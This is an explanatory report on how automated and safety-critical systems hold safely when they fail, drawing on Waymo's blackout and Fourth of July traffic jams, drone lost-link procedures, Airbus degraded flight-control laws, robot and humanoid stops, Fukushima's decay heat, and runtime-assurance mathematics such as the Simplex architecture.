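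Officials also had trouble reaching the company. The head of the city's emergency department told the hearing that her staff had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie resorted to texting Waymo's chief executive about individual cars. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), he told her at 5:46 p.m. that one was blocking a fire truck. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., but the texts suggest that nobody told the mayor immediately.

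### When every car needs help at once

A robotaxi that waits two minutes at a junction is usually just a nuisance. Waiting becomes dangerous when hundreds of cars do it at once, because they share the same roads and human helpers.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If *c* assistants are on duty and each request takes one of them *s* minutes, they can clear *c*/*s* requests a minute. Waits are short as long as the number of requests arriving per minute, *λ*, stays well below that. When *λ* exceeds it, the queue grows by *λ* − *c*/*s* every minute. For example, 70 assistants who need two minutes per request can clear 35 a minute. If 50 requests a minute arrive for 20 minutes, 300 cars are left waiting, and the last of them will stand in the road for almost nine more minutes.

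Waymo's published numbers suggest that bunched requests, slow communication or a badly managed queue contributed to the problem, as well as a shortage of staff. If every one of the 7,000 crossings had required a confirmation, and all had taken place between noon and the pause at 6 p.m., there would have been about 19 requests a minute. Seventy assistants could have handled that as long as each request took less than about 3.6 minutes. This estimate is rough because it leaves out cars that asked for help and never got across, and the assistants also had other cities to serve.

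In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspects that the queue of requests for assistance caused the delays. He has observed that companies across the industry lack good systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests once they exceed capacity, and says a poor system can make delays spiral. He also suggests that the assistants may have answered but the cars rejected their advice. He acknowledges that both explanations are speculation.

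His claim about the road is better supported, since pictures from that night show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. The assistants may then have to free one particular car before any of the others can move. A system that handles each car separately could have them working on cars that are still blocked.

The cars also had to share limited parking space. Waymo had them pull over and then returned them to its depots in waves, which was sensible because a depot can fill up. One widely shared video showed Waymos stopped with their lights blinking outside the depot at 14th and Folsom streets.

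All this undermines the formula *N* × *r* × *T*, because in a blackout *T* and *r* both depend on *N*. More stopped cars mean a longer wait for each, and *r* rises once they begin to block ambulances. Tests of a single car would not reveal this. A blackout also gives all the cars the same reason to stop within the same few hours, so their stops are not independent. If they were, and each of 800 cars spent 0.1 per cent of its time waiting for help, less than one car would be waiting on average, and the chance of finding ten or more waiting at a given moment would be about one in 70 million.

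### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

Waymo's cars again got stuck in large numbers on 4 July 2026, in traffic after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. The company blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. Some cars ran out of battery power and had to wait for a tow. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo's staff and the local authorities took several hours to clear them.

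Sources differ on how many cars were involved. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens were stranded in the Presidio, a park next to the bridge. Waymo, quoted in SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026), mentioned "several vehicles" in the north of the city. The higher count may include every robotaxi caught in the jam, and the lower one only those that broke down. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home* reports only that "a number of" cars with flat batteries needed towing.

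A stationary electric car still uses power for its computers, sensors and heating or cooling, so it can hold for only a limited time, which designers can estimate in advance. The cars that ran out of energy may not have been in a deliberate hold, and some were probably just queuing in traffic. A remote assistant can't help once the energy runs out, because the car can no longer move.

The cars also got in each other's way again. SFist, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that a line of other robotaxis sat behind a disabled Waymo at a corner near the Presidio instead of driving around it. Human drivers slowly realized that the line wasn't moving and overtook it one car at a time.

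### Is stopping still a good default?

Stopping is usually safer than driving on for a single car in trouble. The energy in a crash rises with the square of speed, so a car that slows from 50 to 10 kilometres an hour loses 96 per cent of its kinetic energy. Stopping in a city street mostly delays people, while driving on with a failed sensor puts them at immediate risk.

Waymo's overall safety record is also a reason not to loosen its cars' caution too far. The company's data to June 2026 cover 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas and show 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 185 for Waymo against about 1,026 for human drivers. But the analysis is Waymo's own, and it covers all of the cars' driving, not just their stops. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out incidents such as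 an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi.

Evidence of harm from blocked roads is thinner. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that San Francisco's emergency services first recorded 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department later raised the count to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases had injured anyone, but such harm is hard to prove because a patient who gets worse during a delay might have got worse anyway. Figures for how long the cars were stopped are also hard to find. Slides from the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) say that Cruise did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted, while city records showed minutes to hours. Waymo likewise declined to say at the March 2026 hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

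*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) makes the fullest argument against relying on stopping. The June survey collects publicly documented incidents, with 11 entries in its table, and sorts them by whether the weakness lay in perception, planning or control. In Austin, a robotaxi obstructed an ambulance crew responding to a mass shooting. Also in Austin, cars pulled over because of severe weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and cut off access to narrow streets.

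The table is a set of examples and can't show how often stops go wrong, as Tandon and colleagues acknowledge. Five entries come from a single hearing of the California State Assembly, and one concerns a food delivery robot. Some of the listed cars should have stopped or stayed stopped, including one that drove away from the police. The list also includes the dragged pedestrian, although the Cruise car did further harm by moving off after it had stopped.

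Tandon and colleagues propose that cars cooperate with the people around them instead of just waiting. A car would recognise a police officer's gestures, follow spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb", and use live data about roadworks and kerbs. It would also estimate how likely it is that it has understood an order correctly and that the person has the authority to give it. One gesture recogniser they cite was right almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds per decision, but it was tested under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures. Smoke, bad weather or a partly hidden officer could make it much less reliable.

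These ideas would have helped with some of the stops during the blackout. A robotaxi that an officer can wave through no longer needs one of the 70 remote assistants. The other part of the proposal, more remote guidance and remote driving, could make the bottleneck worse unless companies add staff or links. If cars obey strangers' gestures, people who deliberately immobilise robotaxis would also have a new way to do it.

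Waymo has focused on reducing the number of requests and handling the rest better. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It told the hearing that it had also increased training for its hotline dispatchers and created a system for prioritizing problems. Supervisors also heard about the possibility of paying companies such as the delivery service DoorDash for ad hoc help with stalled cars. Waymo would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

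The outage update is a good fix for dark signals, but it does little for a jam like the one on 4 July, where cars stopped for another reason. An earthquake could cause both problems while also blocking streets and knocking out the phone network. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by LexisNexis, argues that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake. That is reasonable, and a company could begin to provide such proof by simulating its whole fleet with most of its remote assistance unavailable.

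### Who may move a stranded car?

Rules on how an automated car should stop are much more detailed than those on how it may start again. In the European Union, according to Kröger and Brettin, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only when its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. German rules require a remote supervisor to review the manoeuvres the car proposes for returning to traffic. Swiss rules are stricter, allowing only a driver at the scene to move a car that can't move off by itself. ISO 23793-1 requires human interaction before any car resumes operation.

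The Swiss rule prevents a remote operator from making a bad situation worse, but in a blackout it would require a driver for every stuck car. Kröger and Brettin find no procedure in the regulations for a defective car that has to leave the road.

California regulates the company's response. Under a state law, AB 1777, operators have to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. According to Machine Herald (2026), a news site with machine-written articles, the requirement began on 1 July 2026, three days before the jam at the Presidio. First responders can also use an "emergency geofencing" request to tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. San Francisco has little power over robotaxi services because the state regulates them.

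Answering the call within 30 seconds would have spared the city's dispatcher most of those 53 minutes on hold, but it doesn't move the car. A geofence works well for robotaxis that are still driving, but a robotaxi already stopped inside the area, waiting for a remote assistant or out of power, will stay there until somebody frees it or tows it away.

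## How do aircraft, robots and reactors hold when cutting power would do harm?

A robotaxi with a flat battery blocks the road but stays where it is. A drone that loses all power comes down, a walking robot falls over, and a reactor core can melt even after a successful shutdown if cooling stops. Their designers therefore have to plan where the power for a hold will come from.

### What a drone does when its radio link fails

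If the radio link between a drone and its remote pilot fails, the drone follows a procedure chosen in advance. It may wait for the link to return, fly home, land on the spot or deliberately end the flight. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for pilots, lists the minimum contents of such a plan: a route, points to circle, altitudes, a communications procedure and places to bring the drone down if nobody can recover it.

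Waiting makes sense if a building or another radio network has briefly blocked the drone's signal. A multicopter waits by hovering, and a fixed-wing drone waits by circling. Both use energy, so the wait has to end while the drone has enough left for the next step.

Flying home requires a clear path and the right destination. The manual for a drone sold by Topcon, a maker of surveying equipment, lists three procedures, and the pilot must choose one at every start-up. Under one, a drone more than 20 metres above its take-off height flies straight home at its current height. That works over open fields, but elsewhere a hill or a crane may be in the way. TacLink C2's *Drone Lost Link Fail Safe Configuration*, a vendor's guide, warns that most drones record their home position when they power up. If the crew then carries the drone 200 metres to the launch point, it will return to where it was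 powered up instead of the launch point. During a search and rescue operation, the command post may also have moved since take-off.

Mark's *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* describes a US Army Shadow drone that failed to return in late January 2017 and turned up in Colorado, about 1,000 kilometres from its launch site in Arizona.

A delivery drone may be lowering a parcel on a cable when the link fails, and leaving at once would drag the parcel along. In an archived manual from DroneUp, a US delivery company, the drone therefore checks its winch after 45 seconds. If the winch is locked, the drone flies home. If not, it waits 30 seconds for the delivery to finish, then commands the winch to retract and waits another 30. If the winch still hasn't locked after 105 seconds in total, the drone lets the cable run out and flies home.

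Landing on the spot limits how far a drone can stray, but the spot may be a road or a lake. TacLink C2 suggests this option for flights directly above people working at a scene, which seems risky unless they all know that the drone may come down among them.

Ending the flight, for instance by stopping the engine over empty ground, is the only option that protects by cutting power. According to a US Navy training text, *System Considerations*, a drone without redundant systems may need an independent termination system that somebody can activate manually. That system needs its own radio link because the main one may have failed. Activating it by mistake destroys a healthy aircraft.

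### The Predator that switched off its transponder

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US transport accident investigators, traces the crash to the position of a fuel lever. The pilot's console froze, so he switched control to the one beside it without using the checklist. The lever on the second console had been used to adjust a camera and was in the middle position. When that console took over, this position cut off the engine's fuel.

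The engine stopped and the drone switched to battery power. To save electricity, it automatically shut down several systems, including its satellite link and its transponder, the radio device that reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic control. The pilot, whose display was probably blank, sent the drone onto its lost-link route. It began to follow the route but, without an engine, sank until the ground antenna could no longer reach it. Controllers couldn't track it either. It glided out of its reserved airspace and hit the ground within 100 yards (90 metres) of a house, but nobody was hurt.

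The power-saving logic kept the drone on its route but switched off a protective function and a means of recovery. The pilot could probably have restarted the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly, but once the drone was out of radio contact, nobody could send the command. The NTSB asked for a transponder that keeps working after an engine failure, enough reserve power for every system essential to control, and a way to restart the engine without the direct radio link.

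The lost-link route would have been a poor hold even if the engine had kept running. The route was a loop and the drone couldn't land by itself, so without a restored link it would have circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route. The investigators found no standard method for keeping such routes away from towns. They asked for routes that end in a safe crash zone, a modest goal that would at least require someone to choose where the drone comes down.

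### Does a drone without a link still avoid other aircraft?

A drone that loses its control link will avoid other aircraft only if its designers allow it to manoeuvre without asking the pilot. Pilots must normally look out for other aircraft and steer clear of them. A drone has nobody on board to do this, which is why the US Federal Aviation Administration stressed in *N 8900.227* (2013) how heavily drones rely on the control link.

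Larger drones can carry a detect-and-avoid system, in which sensors find nearby traffic and software suggests a manoeuvre. In normal flight, the remote pilot receives the suggestion and decides what to do. If the link is lost, the flight computer on some drones can carry out the most urgent manoeuvres itself, so the sensors, the software and the connection to the autopilot all have to stay on. The transponder also has to stay on so that other aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment can detect the drone.

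An automatic manoeuvre takes the drone off the route controllers expect. Controllers therefore prefer it to return to its approved lost-link altitude once the conflict is over, so that it doesn't cause another.

George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* noted in 2012 that manufacturers and operators used different lost-link procedures, which left controllers unsure where a drone would go. In the Predator's case, the operator had revised its routes without giving controllers the new ones. The *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019), from an FAA advisory committee, called for standard procedures and for each flight plan to include the ground station's phone number. RTCA, a US standards body, has since published guidance, DO-400. According to the news site Unmanned Airspace, it covers every phase of flight from taxiing to landing and aims for behaviour that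 other pilots and controllers can predict.

US rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight were still unfinished in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule was under government review, with a legal deadline of 7 December. The proposal would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. However, pilots can only give way to drones they notice, and small drones are hard to see. The FAA reopened the proposal for comment in January 2026 in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, asking specifically about electronic position signals and right of way.

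### How an airliner loses its protections one by one

An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so it needs degraded modes that last until it lands. On Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces and block commands that would endanger the aircraft. The computers follow rules called control laws, and when sensors, computers or hydraulics fail, the aircraft switches to a simpler law.

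The load factor is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight, and if it gets too high, the structure can break. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The table gives the steps for the A320 and A330 families, omitting small differences between models.

| Control law | What still protects the aircraft | What the crew has lost |
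|---|---|---|
| Normal | limits on load factor, pitch, bank, angle of attack and speed | nothing |
| Alternate | the load factor limit and, after some faults, a gentle push away from a stall or overspeed that the pilot can override | firm limits on pitch, bank, angle of attack and speed |
| Direct | stall and overspeed warnings | all limits, and automatic trim |
| Mechanical backup | nothing automatic | everything except the rudder pedals and the trim wheel |

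Mechanical backup is the closest thing an airliner has to a safe hold. Airbus intended it to keep the aircraft roughly level while the crew restarts the computers.

The flight computers withdraw the protections because acting on wrong data can be worse than not acting. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 over the Indian Ocean was flying in normal law when one of its units sent false angle-of-attack readings. The computers twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening, and more than 100 people were injured.

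Air France flight 447 shows the opposite danger, that a system can lose a protection when it degrades. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed probes of an A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft dropped to alternate law, which has no stall protection. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled because the computers no longer limited its angle of attack as they would have in normal law. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

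The stall warning, which was meant to keep working after the control law changed, sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, because the computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. An already confused crew could easily take that as a sign to pull up again. Designers of a degraded mode need to show whether a warning is silent because there is no danger or because there is no usable data.

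All of these laws except the last need electricity. If both engines stop, a small turbine drops into the airflow and supplies hydraulic pressure and emergency power. How long the aircraft can then hold depends on its height. In August 2001, an Air Transat A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic and glided for about 19 minutes to the Azores with this turbine running. Everyone on board survived.

### Three ways to stop a robot

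A factory robot usually stands on solid ground, so cutting its power is a realistic option. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for the company's robot arms. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest under control and then removes power. A category 2 stop brings the robot to rest under control but leaves the power on.

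When a robot arm's power is cut immediately, its joints keep turning through inertia, so the brakes have to engage at the same moment, according to Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction*. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that every joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path. Rainbow Robotics' *Stop Category* adds that this stop wears the brakes and advises against it unless it's unavoidable. An immediate power cut is still the right response to a fault in the safety-related controls, because a controlled stop would rely on the parts that have failed.

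After a category 2 stop, the robot can enter a monitored standstill. The motors stay powered and hold their position while a safety function checks that nothing moves. If a joint drifts, the safety function cuts the power. Because the robot can resume from a standstill without a restart, this mode is useful when a worker has to load a part every minute. The position sensors and the monitoring have to keep running, since without them the safety function could not detect movement and cut the power.

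*Stop Category*, a glossary from the sensor maker wenglor, limits emergency stops to categories 0 and 1, which both end with the power off, because a powered motor can start again by mistake. That works for an arm bolted to the floor but causes trouble for a robot on two legs.

### Why a humanoid falls over

A humanoid robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints and shifting its feet. If its motors go limp, its knees fold. Brakes that lock every joint make it rigid, and it then stays up if its centre of mass is above its two small feet and it is barely moving, but neither may be true in the middle of a step.

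A rough calculation shows how little time there is. Treat a robot of height *L* = 1.7 metres with locked joints as a uniform rod that pivots at the ground, and let *g* be the acceleration due to gravity. If it starts at rest at a small angle *θ*₀ past its balance point, its lean after *t* seconds is about

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(2*L*/3*g*) ≈ 0.34 seconds

A humanoid robot that loses power one degree past its balance point leans 30 degrees after about 1.4 seconds, so anyone standing beside it would have to move quickly. Its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres an hour), calculated as √(3gL), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the robot's height.

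Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* that an emergency stop has to start a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a stable pose. In their experiment on predicting whether such a stop will succeed, the robot's stable pose is standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body.

The leg motors, joint sensors, balance sensors and control computer must therefore stay on. The robot also uses these parts for walking, so a fault in one of them can both stop the task and remove the protection. A standing robot also holds only as long as its battery lasts. For a long wait, it would be better for the robot to sit or kneel and then cut its own power, which would amount to a category 1 stop with a slow transition. As it lowered itself, it could trap somebody's hand or foot, as the warehouse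 robot could when lowering its load.

ISO is still drafting a standard, 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Among existing standards, according to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes machines that balance, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial settings. By June 2026 the draft of 25785-1 had reached committee consultation, an early stage. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication before mid-2028 seems unlikely. A parallel European project began in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*.

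The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't settle how a humanoid should stop in a home. China has moved faster, and Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* describes its HEIS 2026 as the only complete national standard specifically for humanoids. Elsewhere, companies that use two-legged robots themselves bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*.

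### A reactor keeps heating after it shuts down

A nuclear reactor gets most of its heat from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. Control rods shut the reactor down by entering the core and absorbing the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Fission almost stops within seconds. But the fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive and give off heat as they decay, and operators cannot switch this decay heat off.

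A reactor's decay heat is roughly 7% of its previous power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*. Other sources give lower values. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, gives 6–7% at first and less than 1% within a day, while *Shutdown*, a training text for reactor operators, gives 5–6% at first and less than 1% after about an hour.

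A standard approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, helps to compare them. If a reactor has run at power *P*₀ for *T* seconds, its decay heat *P* at *t* seconds after shutdown is about

*P*/*P*₀ = 0.066 × [*t*⁻⁰·² − (*t* + *T*)⁻⁰·²]

The table applies both sets of figures to a reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts of heat. The formula calculation also assumes the reactor has run for a year.

| Time after shutdown | Engineering Library | Way–Wigner formula |
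|---|---|---|
| At once (one second in the formula) | 70 MW (7%) | 64 MW (6.4%) |
| One hour | 20 MW (2%) | 11 MW (1.1%) |
| One day | 10 MW (1%) | 5 MW (0.5%) |

The formula supports the lower values, but even those require substantial cooling. Ten megawatts of heat boils away about 16 tonnes of water an hour, and the formula still gives 1.4 megawatts after a month. A large power station must remove more heat, since a reactor that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat.

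### Fukushima

When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the grid, so emergency diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the generators and electrical equipment.

By then, decay heat in unit 1, the smallest of the three, was roughly 15 megawatts. The unit had a backup cooling system that needed no pump. Steam rose into a condenser, turned back into water and ran down into the reactor. The steam could reach the condenser only through open valves. Investigators concluded that as the batteries failed, the control logic sent a signal to close the valves, a precaution meant for a broken pipe. The staff took hours to realise that the condenser wasn't cooling the reactor, and the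 fuel probably began to melt that evening.

Steam-driven pumps cooled unit 3 for about a day and a half and unit 2 for nearly three days. When the pumps stopped, the fuel in those reactors melted too. Hot metal in the cores reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded and wrecked several reactor buildings.

Without electricity, the staff also lost their instruments. They took batteries out of cars and wired them to gauges to find out how much water was left in the reactors. A reactor's cooling and the instruments that monitor it therefore both have to outlast the worst power cut. Some newer designs reduce the need for electricity. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, can cool its core for 72 hours by gravity and natural circulation, without pumps or action by operators.

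Losing power can also do harm at a chemical plant. In August 2017, floods from Hurricane Harvey cut the power at an Arkema plant in Crosby, Texas, which had already stopped production. Its stock of organic peroxides still had to be refrigerated, because these chemicals break down and catch fire when they warm up. The backup power also failed. Workers moved the chemicals into refrigerated trailers, but some of the trailers lost their cooling too, and their contents burned.

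### Should losing power trigger the protection?

Reactors are designed to shut down without electricity. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods drop in when the power fails. The Fukushima reactors used electrically controlled valves that open when the current stops, letting stored pressure drive the rods up from below. Process engineers call this approach de-energise-to-trip, and they apply it to fuel valves by fitting a spring that shuts the valve unless power holds it open. A cut cable or blown fuse causes a spurious trip, which is a nuisance but leaves the plant protected.

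In many fire-suppression systems, by contrast, a detector has to send current to a valve to release water or gas, so nothing is released without power. (Ordinary sprinklers are an exception, because heat breaks a small glass bulb in each one and lets the pressurized water out.) Designers accept this dependence on power because a false release can do harm. Carbon dioxide, for example, puts out fires by displacing oxygen, and it can suffocate anyone in the room.

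Suppose a plant loses power twice a year, for three hours each time. A de-energise-to-trip system shuts the plant down unnecessarily twice a year. A system that needs power to act and has no backup leaves the plant unprotected for six hours a year. If fires started at random, only about one in 1,460 would fall within those hours, which would favour the second design. The real share is higher because an earthquake or an electrical fault can start a fire and cut the power together.

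Engineers therefore supply such systems with backup batteries, raise an alarm when the main supply fails, and send a small current through the wiring at all times so that a broken wire can be detected before a fire starts. The US fire alarm code, NFPA 72, generally requires enough backup power for 24 hours of standby followed by five minutes of alarm. That covers most power cuts, but not one that lasts for days, as at Crosby.

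## How can a system know that a safe hold is within reach?

A machine needs time to reach a safe hold and will fail if it starts too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet (60 centimetres) from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. Engineers therefore need to know whether a machine could still stop safely, as well as whether it is safe now.

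The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which F-16 fighters have carried since 2014, checks for human pilots whether a safe hold is within reach. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

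### Three sets of states

A machine's state, *x*, is a list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its position, speed and battery charge. The mathematics uses three sets of states.

| Set | States it contains | For a car approaching a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Safe states, *S* | those that break no safety limit | anywhere short of the wall |
| Recoverable states, *R* | those from which the backup controller can bring the machine to a hold without leaving *S* | far enough away to brake |
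| Holding states, *H* | those in which the machine can wait at an acceptable risk | stopped short of the wall |

"Safe" has a weak meaning here, because a car about to hit the wall is still in *S*. Hobbs and colleagues instead call *S* the constraint set and reserve "safe" for states from which the machine can stay within its limits indefinitely.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of methods for self-driving cars, give a formal condition for a successful fail-safe manoeuvre. Let *x*ₖ be the state after *k* steps with the backup controller in charge. The starting state *x*₀ is recoverable if there is some finite number of steps *K* such that

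*x*ₖ ∈ *S* for 0 ≤ *k* ≤ *K*, and *x*ₖ ∈ *H* for all *k* ≥ *K*

So *H* lies inside *R*, which lies inside *S*. The size of *R* depends on the backup controller. If the backup can only brake in a straight line, *R* is smaller than if it can also steer. A better controller could still rescue the system from some states outside *R*. In the rest, which Zheng and colleagues call the inevitable failure set, no command can prevent the accident.

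A set is invariant if a machine that starts in it stays in it. *R* is invariant under the backup controller, because each step along a successful route to a hold leaves the machine further along the same route. *H* has to be invariant too, or the hold won't last.

### The switching rule

At each step the main controller proposes an action *u*, and a decision module computes the next state, *f*(*x*, *u*). The main controller may act only if that next state is in *R*. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. If wind or a slippery floor makes the next state uncertain, every possible next state has to be in *R*.

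If the machine is in *R* now, it will still be in *R* one step later. If the main controller acts, the next state is in *R* because the decision module has just checked it. If the backup acts, the next state is in *R* because *R* is invariant under the backup. Repeating the argument shows that the machine never leaves *R*, and so never leaves *S*. The proof uses no facts about the main controller, which could be a neural network or a person.

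Each check has to cover the whole interval until the next check. Under the version of the rule in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the main controller may not run for another interval if the machine could reach a forbidden state during that interval or after the switch to the backup. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut. Designers shrink the set *R* by a margin based on the length of the interval and the fastest rate at which the state can change, and the system switches to the backup when the machine leaves the smaller set.

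The formal condition allows *K* to be any finite number, so a hold that takes an hour to reach would qualify. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing backup-controller design methods for setting no real-time deadline for the correction. A designer who needs a deadline can cap *K*, which makes *R* smaller.

### How much road does a stop need?

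Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary lorry. Its backup controller needs *t* = 0.5 seconds to take over and apply the brakes, which then slow the car at *a* = 6 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/12 ≈ 43 metres

The car is recoverable if the lorry is at least 43.3 metres away. But the switching rule applies to the next state, so waiting to switch until the lorry is 43.3 metres away is too late. If the car checks ten times a second, it covers 2 metres between checks, so the main controller may hold its speed only if the lorry is at least 45.3 metres away now. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared requires at least 46.1 metres, because the car will be slightly faster at the next check. At 45.7 metres, the car may keep its speed but not accelerate.

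This assumes that the car may stop in its lane, which is usually not an acceptable hold on a motorway. If the car must reach a lay-by and the next one is 800 metres away, it is recoverable only if it could still drive and steer that far after a fault, which is much harder to ensure than 43 metres of braking.

### How long can a stopped vehicle wait?

A stationary vehicle has 9 kilowatt-hours of energy left, and its computers, sensors, lights and heating draw 3 kilowatts, so it can hold for 9/3 = 3 hours. After that, its lights and radio will shut off. Strictly speaking, it isn't in *H*, because a machine can remain in a holding state indefinitely.

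Before then, somebody has to recharge the vehicle, tow it away, or leave it in a condition that is acceptable without power, such as off the road with the brakes mechanically locked and nobody inside. These steps take time and energy, so they have to start before the three hours are up. If driving to a car park would use 1.5 kilowatt-hours, the vehicle has to set off within (9 − 1.5)/3 = 2.5 hours. If it can't drive and a tow truck needs 90 minutes to arrive, the operator has to send the truck within the first 90 minutes.

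The vehicle can also hold for longer by using less power. Suppose that after half an hour it turns off everything except its warning lights, radio and battery monitor, which together draw 1 kilowatt. It has 7.5 kilowatt-hours left, enough for another 7.5 hours. However, it can no longer detect people around it, and it has to save enough energy to restart its computers if it needs to move.

### Using a simple controller to guard a complex one

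The best-known design based on the switching rule is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler one stands by to take over. The simpler controller uses well-understood methods that sacrifice performance for stability.

Sha later explained the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program works on the list through a verified interface that lets it rearrange items but not change, add or delete them. A checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts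 the list, so the result is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

Steering is harder to check because a checker often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. It can still work out whether the simple controller could stabilise the machine afterwards. Simplex rejects a command that might lead to instability and accepts any other, even if it can't confirm that the command is correct. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has new, complex flight software and a second controller based on the Boeing 747's, a design with more than 25 years of service. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the old design can handle.

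Simplex protects a machine only if faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller and the simple controller always runs on time. The original design covers only faults in the complex controller, so its guarantee doesn't hold if the simple controller or the decision module fails.

### How do designers find the recoverable set?

The switching rule is easy to state, but *R* is hard to calculate. Designers can calculate it in advance, though this usually leaves out many recoverable states. Calculating it while the machine is running may take too long. If *R* is too small, the backup takes over unnecessarily, and if it is too large, the machine isn't safe.

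| Method | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | finds an energy-like quantity that always falls under the backup controller and treats every state below some level as recoverable | the region is often much too small |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | solves an equation for the largest region that any controller could keep safe | impractical for about five or more state variables without simplifications |
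| Barrier function | limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of a safe region | hard to construct, and sometimes no command satisfies it |
| Online prediction | calculates every state the machine could reach next | may not finish in time |
| Scenario tree | plans for several possible futures at once | grows quickly with the number of futures |

A barrier function *B* measures how far the machine is from the edge of the region. Instead of switching controllers, a filter changes the main controller's command as little as possible so that

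*B*(next state) ≥ (1 − *γ*) × *B*(current state)

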